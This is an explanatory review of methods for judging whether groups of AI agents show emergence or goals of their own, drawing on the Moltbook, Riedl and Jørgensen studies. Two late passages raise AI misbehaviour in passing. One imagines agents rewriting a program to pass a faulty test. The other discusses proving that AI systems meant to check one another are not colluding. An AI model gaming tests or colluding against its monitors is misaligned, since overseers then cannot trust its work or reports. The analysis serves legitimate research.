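In the first tier, 0.19% of the questions received a correct comment, and the discussion reached the right answer for 0.14%. Working alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. One problem in the second tier asked for a basketball player's total points over four years. Other planted comments mentioned that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points in each, so an agent that read them all could work out the answer of 3,360. In the third tier, an agent only had to read the last number and add one, two or three, but most replies were still spam or off topic.

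Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and that the main obstacle on Moltbook is how little the agents interact. Conversations elsewhere on the site also rarely went beyond one round of replies.

The data support this conclusion about interaction much better than they support any conclusion about reasoning. Only 35 of the exam questions received any comments. Four of those 35 had a correct comment, while GPT-5.2 alone answered five correctly and Sonnet 4.6 alone answered seven. Differences of one to three questions could easily be due to chance.

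The same problem affects a further test of whether the discussions contained useful hints. Li and colleagues removed any explicit answers and showed the remaining comments to nine models. Three did better with the comments, five did worse and one was unchanged. GPT-5.2 improved from three correct answers to five, but it had also scored five on the same questions in the earlier run, without any comments.

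#### Was the baseline fair?

The definition compares a group with its own best member, but Li and colleagues did not measure any member of Moltbook alone. They chose GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 as the most capable and most widely used models behind the site's agents, and assumed that no agent there could do better.

Their own results cast doubt on that assumption. In the test of hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 15 of the 35 questions correctly before it saw any comments, more than either of the two chosen models. If any agent on Moltbook used that Gemini model, the group's best member was stronger than the baseline, and the group fell further short of that member than Li and colleagues reported.

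The baseline was probably too high for the typical member, since owners pay for the models their agents use and many presumably chose cheap ones. This doesn't matter under the strict definition, which ignores typical members, because some of the two million agents surely ran on a leading model. But the typical member's ability does matter for explaining why the group failed. If the few agents that commented on a question were weak, their wrong answers are evidence only about those agents, not about how they interacted.

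The conditions also differed. The experimenters asked the single models to solve each problem, but nobody asked the agents on Moltbook, whose instructions came from their owners and the site. A large group of mathematicians would also score close to zero on questions they did not attempt. The result is therefore good evidence that Moltbook does not solve hard problems spontaneously, but weak evidence that its agents *could* not solve them together. It hardly bears on whether the site has structure or goals of its own, since a group with other goals might also ignore exam questions.

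A fairer test would start with the agents that did comment. With their owners' help, an experimenter could ask each agent the same question privately, using the same model and instruction files and allowing it as much text as the whole discussion contained. The discussion would have to outperform both the best of these agents and a vote among them. Li and colleagues' second tier suggests that this test is worth running because 11 of the 12 agents that attempted the arithmetic got it right. However, a single agent produced each of those answers by reading a few comments and multiplying some numbers.

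## Testing for structure in the whole that the members lack

A group can be organised without performing well, or perform well without being organised, so comparing scores can't settle whether it is organised. That requires examining how its members' behaviour combines over time. The most developed methods for doing this come from information theory.

### Information that no member has

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If one agent makes a random yes-or-no choice and another always copies it, the two choices share 1 bit. If the second agent copies the choice only 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, they share about 0.53 bits. Two independent choices share none. In symbols,

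I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* at the start and H(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning *X*.

Suppose two agents each pick one of two files at random, and we want to know whether they picked different files. The answer is the exclusive-or of their choices. Knowing only one agent's choice leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so neither choice alone has any mutual information with the answer. The two choices together determine the answer, so they provide 1 bit of information about it. Because this information is available only from the combination, this is a case of pure synergy.

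Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that no group's behaviour should count as emergent unless its members carry synergy about outcomes that matter to the task. They use a method that splits what two members reveal about an outcome into four parts:

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + redundant + synergistic

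Redundant information is what either member could supply alone. The data give only three quantities: what each of the two members reveals separately, and what they reveal together. To work out four parts from these three, an analyst must first choose a definition of one part, and theorists have proposed many definitions that don't always agree.

Suppose two agents each write half of a program. Each half works with a probability of one half, and the program runs only if both halves work. One common definition, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the members provide separately, gives 0.5 bits of synergy about whether the program runs. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas work through for the same kind of system, gives 0.31 bits. The number of terms in a full decomposition also grows so fast with group size that the method is impractical for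 six or more members.

### A practical criterion

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offered a shortcut that needs no definition of redundancy. An analyst chooses some feature *V* of the whole group, such as the average position of a flock, and calculates

score = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(member *k* now; *V* next)

The first term measures how well the group's state predicts its next state. The sum adds up how well each member's state alone predicts the group's next state. A positive score satisfies their definition of causal emergence, though "causal" here refers only to predictive power. Four systems, each with two members, show how the score behaves.

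| What the members do | Feature of the group | Group's prediction | Members' predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random each time, except that they always differ or always match | Whether they differ | 1 bit | 0 + 0 | +1 |
| Both hold the same bit for ever | That bit | 1 bit | 1 + 1 | −1 |
| Do both of these things at once, with separate bits | Both features | 2 bits | 1 + 1 | 0 |
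| Each hold their own bit for ever and ignore each other | How many of the bits are 1 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 + 0.5 | +0.5 |

In the first system, the exclusive-or persists although each member's behaviour is random, so the score is +1. In the second, the members are copies, and the formula subtracts the same bit twice. Ten copies would score −9. The third system has the same bit of synergy as the first, but redundancy cancels it out. A zero or negative score is therefore inconclusive, as Rosas and colleagues point out. This matters for AI agents because copies of one model are likely to behave redundantly.

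Redundancy may also have masked structure in real animals. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026), Sas, Rosas and colleagues analysed recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, in a shallow tank. The fish visibly moved as a group, but the average score for their centre of mass was −0.01. When Sas and colleagues added back the information that all ten fish shared, which the formula had subtracted ten times instead of once, the score rose to 0.98. The same correction raised the score of a tightly circling simulated flock from −1.39 to 0.66.

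The fourth system shows the opposite problem, that a positive score does not prove the members interact. Its two members are unconnected, yet it scores +0.5 because neither alone determines the count. The correction makes this worse, at least with the definition of redundancy that Sas and colleagues used. That definition treats equal amounts of information as shared even when the contents differ, so the correction would raise the system's score to +1. Much of the ayu's information probably was shared, because they followed very similar paths, but the corrected score alone can't establish that.

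A positive score is not evidence of intelligence, even when the members interact. Rosas and colleagues applied the criterion to the Game of Life, using the types of pattern on the board as the feature, and got a score of 0.58.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl's experiment is the most thorough attempt to apply these measures to AI agents. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are.

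Agents that all think alike make the same guess, so their guesses can fail to add up to the target. If the target is 83, ten guesses of 8 make 80 and ten guesses of 9 make 90, so some agents have to guess 8 while others guess 9. Earlier research found that human groups solve this game by settling into complementary roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and told the agents to think about what others might guess and to complement the group.

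Riedl calculated the practical criterion, using the group's error as the feature *V*. Riedl also measured pairwise synergy, which is how much two agents' guesses together predict about their next guesses that neither predicts alone. A third measure was how well sets of three agents predict the group's next error.

Short records inflate all such measures, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. Some shuffles moved short blocks of rounds to different points in the game, and others swapped guesses between agents. A group passed at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored as high as the real one.

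The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Result with GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above the shuffled baseline | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |
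| Groups whose agents differ consistently | Fewest | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group showed emergence, but that only the third prompt turned them into integrated, goal-directed collectives. Agents given that prompt differed most from one another, and their guesses best predicted where the group would go next. However, pairwise synergy was least common in these groups, and sets of three agents predicted little more than the best pair among them. Much of the extra predictability therefore came from agents responding to the feedback in similar ways. The third prompt also instructed agents to complement one another, so some of the complementarity was built in, although the prompt didn't specify who should guess high and who low.

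The results for pairwise synergy also depend on the method of analysis. Riedl's main analysis sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. With three categories, and after Riedl removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed but the third kind failed (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that keep halving the range, only the third kind passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this the stricter test, and it does address the problem of unconnected members with regular habits. But an analyst who could choose either test after seeing the results could support either conclusion. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting the choice of members, outcome, time step and definition of redundancy, with at least one alternative for each.

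#### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups with each prompt. The p-values below combine all the groups for each model.

| Model | Success with the three prompts | Practical criterion | Pairwise synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | p = 1.00 | p < 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | p = 0.015 | p < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | p = 0.66 | p < 0.001 |
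| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

Pairwise synergy appeared with every model, even Llama 8B, whose groups mostly swung between too high and too low without hitting the target. Gemini's groups succeeded most often but failed the combined test of the practical criterion. They did pass a different version of it with two of the three prompts. So neither measure reliably predicts which groups will succeed.

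Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and no whole number lies between them. Many recognised that the others' guesses might be changing but couldn't decide what to do about it. Riedl had to instruct the agents to repeat their last guess after reconsidering it more than once.

#### Two limits on the result

With GPT-4.1, the success rates of the three kinds of group did not differ significantly. The prompts changed how the agents coordinated, but there is no clear evidence that this helped them win. Riedl found that groups with both more synergy and more redundancy in the first ten rounds were more likely to succeed (p = 0.014), though neither predicted success by itself. This makes sense because the game requires agents to pursue the same total with different guesses. But Riedl randomized the prompts, not the amounts of synergy, so something else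 about the successful groups could explain the link.

The second limit concerns the practical criterion, which only about 3.5% of the individual GPT-4.1 groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value for all 600 groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen because Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which can add up many individually weak results. If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would pass at the 5% level, but the combined p-value would be far below 10⁻¹⁶.

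Many groups may have had a little synergy, too little to detect in a single game. Alternatively, the shuffled baseline may have been slightly too low for most groups, and this small bias may have added up, as it could have in the Global Consciousness Project. Shuffling blocks of rounds disrupts each agent's own habits as well as the connections between agents, so habits alone could put the real data above the baseline. Riedl's further checks, including the one with simulated agents, make this bias a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

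The evidence for pairwise synergy is stronger, because about 32% of individual groups passed that test and 20% passed a more conservative version. A useful further baseline would be to give each agent the feedback from a different recorded game, so that it played as usual but no longer responded to its own group. Any synergy that remained would not be due to interaction.

Riedl warns that synergy "should not be interpreted as implying sophisticated cognition or consciousness", and notes that similar structure arises in much simpler systems, such as models of contagion. The experiment was also not meant to show that a group beats a single agent. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time.

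### Causal emergence

Shuffling can show that a pattern in the data is unlikely to be an accident, but not what would happen if someone changed the system. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues proposed a measure based on interventions. It rests on the idea that a description that leaves out detail may identify causes more clearly than a complete one. For example, a thermostat reads 20°C because of the room's temperature, not the exact position of every air molecule, since many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

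Suppose a team of agents is either paused or active, and an active team can divide up the work in three ways. Every hour, an active team picks one of the three at random, and a paused team stays paused. To calculate what Hoel calls effective information, an experimenter puts the team into each of its four states equally often and measures the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one. The result is 0.81 bits out of a possible 2, because the experimenter can't predict which arrangement an active team will adopt next.

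If the experimenter describes the team only as active or paused, and puts it into each of those two states equally often, the result is 1 bit, because an active team always stays active and a paused team always stays paused. The simpler description scores 0.19 bits more than the more detailed one. Hoel and colleagues called such a gain causal emergence.

The main objection is that the two figures come from different experiments. The team is active three-quarters of the time when the four detailed states are equally likely, but half the time when the two team states are. If the experimenter makes the team active half the time in both cases, dividing that half equally among the three active arrangements, the detailed description also scores 1 bit and the gain disappears. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that the original theory depended on this choice of probabilities. He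 lists among its critics the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, add that interventions on Hoel's higher-level variables are ambiguous. "Make the team active" doesn't specify which of the three arrangements to set up. The ambiguity is harmless here because all three have the same effects. But if one of them usually led to a pause, the result would depend on which arrangement the experimenter chose.

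Hoel's 2025 version discards simplified descriptions that misrepresent how the detailed system behaves, which deals with cases like that one. It also replaces effective information with a score between 0 and 1:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is high when each state leads reliably to a particular next state, and specificity is high when different states lead to different next states. Hoel starts from the most detailed description, simplifies it step by step, and credits each step with what it adds to the score. A system can therefore have causes at several levels, whereas the original theory picked out only the best one.

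Hoel argues that the new version does not depend on equally frequent interventions. In the example, the score rises from 0.41 to 1 if all four states are equally likely, and it still rises, from 0.5 to 1, if the team is active half the time in both descriptions. But the score is effective information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states. In this second case, both descriptions carry 1 bit, which is half the maximum for four states and all of it for two. The simpler description therefore scores higher because it has fewer states, even though it predicts nothing more.

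Hoel sees this reduction in uncertainty as what higher levels contribute. This is a coherent way to define a good causal description, and it could help someone decide whether to manage a team through its overall state or its individual members. But it is not evidence that the team can do anything beyond what its members and their arrangement make possible.

Even a system with eight states has 4,140 possible groupings of those states, and Hoel concedes that searching every grouping becomes impossible for larger systems. If a judge estimates the probabilities from a short record and then looks for the best grouping, some groupings will score well by luck. The judge should therefore choose the grouping in advance, which the original theory already requires, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the field. A low score doesn't prove that the system lacks organisation. If every state already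 leads with certainty to its own distinct next state, grouping states can't raise the score, however well the members work together.

### A simpler description that predicts

Whichever measure a judge uses, the shorter, predictive description that Krakauer and colleagues require must also "screen off" the details. Someone who knows that description should gain little by also learning what the individual parts are doing.

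This test differs from the practical criterion, which compares the group's state with each member separately, not with all of them together. The two members that hold the same bit forever score −1 on the practical criterion but easily pass this test, since one bit describes the pair and predicts everything it will do. The two unconnected members also pass if we care only about their count. A good summary can exist without any interaction between members, which is one reason Krakauer and colleagues also ask for the local mechanism that produces the large-scale behaviour.

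For the dozen agents writing a program, a judge could propose a short description that gives the number of failing tests, the number of unfinished parts and whether two agents are editing the same file. One statistical model would predict the next hour's progress from this description, and another would predict it from the complete logs. If the second model did no better on new runs, the short description would have screened off the details, meaning that they added nothing to the prediction. The runs must be new because a model given complete logs can fit old runs by memorising chance details. Riedl did not make this comparison, so the guessing game shows synergy but not that the group's error adequately summarises its ten members.

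Stronger evidence would be that the system itself uses the simpler description. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, which looked like a compact summary it had learned. A later study suggested that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model relied on it.

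A group of agents is easier to investigate because its members communicate in words. If the agents keep a shared summary of the project, an experimenter can change one line, for example by marking an unfinished part as finished, and see whether they reorganise their work to match. If they carry on as before, the summary may still be useful to people watching them, but it does not coordinate their work. A stricter form of this check, called causal abstraction, requires interventions on the simpler description of the group to match interventions on its members. It can also help test whether the group is an agent.

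## Deciding whether a group has goals of its own

We can sometimes predict what a group does from a short description that doesn't mention a goal, just as we can predict a factory's output from the number of half-built cars. To say that the group has a goal is to claim also that it acts as it does because of what its actions bring about. If the dozen AI agents deliver a program that passes its tests, passing them may have been the group's goal, or it may just be the result of each agent doing a separate job.

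### The same end by different routes

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made an early attempt to define purpose by behaviour alone. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not directed towards any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it corrects its own course using negative feedback, which means that the size of its remaining error controls what it does next.

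Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. If the machine corrects itself too strongly, it overshoots further each time, much as some patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water while bringing it to their mouth. So a group that keeps swinging around a target, as Riedl's weakest groups did in the guessing game, may still be aiming at it.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later named two signs of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which builds on work by Daniel McShea, defines plasticity as a tendency to find the same path from different starting points, and persistence as a tendency to return to that path after a disturbance. Neither requires an intention. An experimenter could look for plasticity in the dozen agents by starting some runs with an empty folder and others with a badly broken program, then checking whether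 every run ends with a program that passes the same tests. The experimenter could look for persistence by deleting a finished file halfway through a run.

A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling shows both signs. It brings a room to 20°C from 16°C or from 24°C, and returns it to 20°C after someone opens a window. The Internet shows them too, since routers send data around a failed cable. If these signs were enough to establish a goal, almost any feedback device would have one, and learning that a group of AI agents had a goal would tell us very little.

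A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom and returns there after a nudge, so it seems to pass a test for goals based on reaching the same end state from different starting points and after disturbances. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that Nagel added a condition called "orthogonality" to exclude results of simple physical law like this one, but Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. He also observes that Nagel and his opponents assumed they already knew which behaviour was goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those cases. Okasha doubts that they were entitled to this assumption, because people may be projecting goals onto nature. The problem is worse for groups, since people don't agree even on the supposedly clear cases.

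A stricter sign of a goal is that the system finds another way to reach it when the usual way fails. A thermostat keeps switching on a broken heater, whereas a hungry animal that finds one source of food empty looks for another. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a related "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and it is implausible that one physical mechanism covers all these actions and nothing else. The actions are united by the fact that the animal does what it thinks will get it food. In a thermostat, the same mechanism closes the switch every time, so ascribing a goal to the thermostat doesn't unite any actions that the mechanism doesn't already unite.

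Suppose the dozen agents lose their test server. In some runs they write a simple replacement, in others they borrow another team's server, and in others they ask the manager for help. The aim of testing the program explains these responses better than any routine does. But a single AI agent can often find such a workaround alone, so a judge should check whether the workaround depended on several agents changing what they did.

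### Predicting a system from its goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) makes successful prediction the test of whether a system has beliefs and goals. He describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, an observer can predict that a chess program won't take a knight if doing so would lose its rook.

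Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by attributing beliefs and desires to it has beliefs in the fullest sense of the word. The system can be made of anything, so a group could qualify. He contrasts this strategy with astrology, whose predictions are often so vague that almost any outcome fits them. The claim that "the group wants to succeed" is similarly vague.

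The strategy works on a surprisingly wide range of things, so it matters how it compares with other strategies. Dennett applies it to clams and thermostats, and recalls an electrician who explained that lightning "wants" to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. In *Dennett's Ark*, published in the London Review of Books, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird explains that we adopt the intentional stance because it gives the right predictions and no other stance would work so well. The second condition fails for lightning, because physicists have better methods, and for a thermostat, because the rule "heat when the room is below 20°C" predicts as much as the goal does.

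A group's behavior, unlike that of a thermostat or lightning, might also be explained by its members having goals while the group itself has none. A judge could write down what the dozen agents would do in a new situation according to each of three descriptions: the rules of the software that runs them, the agents' separate instructions and aims, and a single goal for the whole group. The single goal is worth ascribing if it predicts better than the other descriptions, or about as well from far less information.

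Levin and Resnik (2026) defend a more permissive approach in *Mind Everywhere*, judging talk of goals by whether it is testable and whether it helps researchers discover new capabilities. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* warns against using such talk indiscriminately, but accepts that it can be a useful shorthand for describing a system that physics and chemistry could fully explain. On both views, someone can ascribe a goal to a group without claiming that anything mysterious has been added to its members.

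### Formal tests of agency

#### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They define a device as a system that can be described directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent as one that can be described by the goal it pursues. They start from even odds and use Bayes' rule to multiply them by the likelihood ratio between the two descriptions.

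They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model predicted each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The agent model assumed the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | How many times more probable it made the path |
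|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

A clumsy agent can therefore still count as an agent. However, because the method allowed only two answers, for the random path it gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, even though neither model explained that path well.

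The result also depends on whether the agent model allows the goal to change. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent model made this path about 700 trillion times more probable than the device model did if the goal could change, but about a trillion times less probable if it could not. Someone who claims that a group has a goal could similarly explain away any lapse as a change of goal, so whoever assesses the claim should decide beforehand how often the goal may change. Orseau and colleagues apply a small penalty for each change.

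The device in this test was also limited to reacting to the neighbouring square. A device with a map might have predicted the walk to the balloon just as well. For a group of AI agents, a fair device model would have to include everything the software's rules and the members' instructions can do.

#### If actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

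Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, will start choosing left. A mouse that goes right out of habit won't.

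A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, for most programs trained by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns. The judge therefore needs to know whether a group adapts by itself or its owners adapt it.

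The same method can help identify which goal a group has. While the tests are sound, the dozen agents will behave the same way whether they aim to pass the tests or to produce a working program. Suppose an experimenter introduces a fault into one of the tests, so that a correct program fails it. The agents will alter the program to satisfy the faulty test if they aim to pass the tests, but will leave the program alone and report the fault if they aim to produce a working program.

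The answer depends on what the judge chooses to measure. Kenton and colleagues note that if a system's real objective is missing from the list of variables, their method will instead label the variables that lead to it as objectives. If nobody records the manager's approval, a group that seeks it may appear to want only to pass tests. The method also has trouble counting agents. When a human and a robot both pursue the human's preferences, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake.

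#### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how much a goal helps to predict behaviour:

score = average log-probability of the actions under the best goal-based model − average log-probability under random choice

The goal-based models cover every level of competence, so a system can score above zero without being good at pursuing its goal. Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms, and a coin toss gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

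A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 as well, because the score measures only how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Easy goals score lower for the same reason. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, ideal behaviour scored lower because more ways of behaving would have reached the target. Likewise, if a group's supposed goal is only to produce some code, success is weak evidence that the group was pursuing that goal.

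Comparing a system with random choice is a weak test. A thermostat gets the maximum score because it always makes the choice that brings the room closer to 20°C, but Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent by itself, and Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case. A high score for a group would show only that its behaviour was not random with respect to the goal, so the judge would still have to compare the goal with the members' routines.

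#### Some goal fits any behaviour

Jørgensen and colleagues showed that a goal under which every outcome is equally good fits even a stone. At the other extreme, a goal can specify exactly what the system did. Whatever the dozen agents write between Monday and Friday, an observer can say that their goal was to write precisely those files at precisely those times. This goal fits their behavior perfectly but doesn't help predict what they will do the following week. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the goal may refer to a system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would reveal little.

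To avoid the trap, experimenters can state the goal in terms of results, such as passing tests or winning customers, and leave out the system's own actions. They can also penalise complicated goals. Neither method guarantees that a search will find the right goal. In the simulated grid, the ideal way to reach any of several target squares was to go to the nearest ones, so the search identified only those squares as the system's goal. Similarly, a group that wants a working program and always writes it in Python may appear to want a Python program. The experimenter can test this by making Python unavailable and checking whether the group writes the program in another language.

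### When several agents act as one

Each of these tests applies to something already identified as a possible agent. Jørgensen and colleagues extend the tests to groups. They ascribe collective agency to a group when they can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

#### The actor and the critic

The main example is a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards, with two parts called an actor and a critic. The critic forecasts the reward for each possible action, and its objective is to make its forecasts accurate. The actor chooses an action, and its objective is to get the highest forecast.

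The critic and the actor together behave like one agent that wants the reward, even though neither has the reward as its objective. Suppose a red button gives a reward 30% of the time and a green one 70%. The critic forecasts 0.3 and 0.7, and the actor presses green. If an experimenter swaps the probabilities, the critic revises its forecasts and the actor presses red. But the critic's objective is to forecast accurately, whether the reward is high or low, and the actor's is to get a high forecast, even if the forecast is wrong.

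This matters for safety because an established method for finding what an AI system has an incentive to influence can miss a group's goal. Applied to each part separately, the method suggests that neither has an incentive to change the state of the world on which the reward depends, although the pair clearly acts to change it. Saying that the actor wants the reward would also be a mistake, because it credits a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* describes this kind of mistake as a form of the "metonymic fallacy".

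#### A model that survives interventions

Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the pair could be modelled as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it using causal abstraction. They specify which parts of the detailed system correspond to each part of the one-agent model, and how to translate values and interventions. The one-agent model is acceptable if changing the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same prediction as making the corresponding change directly in the one-agent model. This must hold for every intervention that the translation covers, and also when nobody intervenes.

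In the button example, the one-agent model leaves out the critic and keeps the action, the state of the world and the reward. The detailed model and the one-agent model give the same choice of button whatever probabilities the experimenter sets. The action also responds to changes in the probabilities, so the actor and critic together count as a non-trivial agent.

The actor and the critic form a collective agent although they have different objectives. Having the same objective, on the other hand, is not enough. Suppose that two AI agents must each choose an old or a new file format, and that both get the same payoff:

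| | Second agent: old | Second agent: new |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: old** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent: new** | 0 | 2 |

A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new format for both. But two agents that each respond to the other's current choice can get stuck with the old format, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Modeling this pair as one agent is therefore wrong, unless each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice, in which case both choose the new format. So finding the same aim in every agent's instructions doesn't show that they act as one agent, because that can also depend on what they expect of one another.

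#### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can show a group is *not* a non-trivial agent. It applies when three conditions hold:

- The one-agent model passes the intervention test, and every change one can make in it corresponds to some possible change in the detailed system.
- The one-agent model keeps every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends.
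- Each member whose decisions make up the group's decision follows a fixed policy, which stays the same however the rest of the system works.

A non-trivial agent has to change its policy in some circumstances. If no member ever changes its policy, and the model keeps all the information the members respond to, the group's policy can't change either.

The condition about information is easy to overlook. Suppose the members always fix code when they get bug reports and release it when they face deadlines, but the one-agent model records both bug reports and deadlines as "urgent messages". If deadlines become more common, the group will seem to have changed its policy on urgent messages, although no member has changed how they respond to either.

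Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help to show that AI systems meant to check one another are not colluding. Whether this result applies to language models depends on how the judge describes them. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, but its behavior can change as it reads new messages. The result may apply if the judge treats the whole conversation as information given to a fixed policy, but not if the judge counts adaptation during the conversation as a change of policy. Under the first description, the individual agents aren't non-trivial agents either, so the result would not show that the group lacks something its members have.

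#### Countries that vote on pollution

To show how one might measure collective agency in practice, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 5 countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world's total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. People thus benefit from some pollution at home but suffer increasingly from both their own country's pollution and the world's. The simulated interventions, which might represent taxes or campaigns, reduce *a* by different amounts for different citizens.

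The simplified model ignores the citizens and treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences change the countries' utility functions. They then tested the model's predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with the prediction that pollution would stay at its level before any intervention.

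| Voting rule | How a country sets its pollution | Error with countries as agents | Error assuming no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Maximises its citizens' total utility, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | Adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | Lets one citizen, drawn at random, decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

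The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule succeeds because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the individual functions. Each country therefore maximises a function of the kind the model assumes, and the remaining error comes from estimating it. The 88.6% result for median voting is more informative because median voting doesn't guarantee that a country maximises such a function.

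Under a random dictator, the country acts in any single vote exactly like one agent, the citizen who happens to be in charge. But it has no stable goal from one vote to the next, so a model based only on the citizens' preferences can't predict what it will do. This is a good reason to test a group's supposed goal over many occasions.

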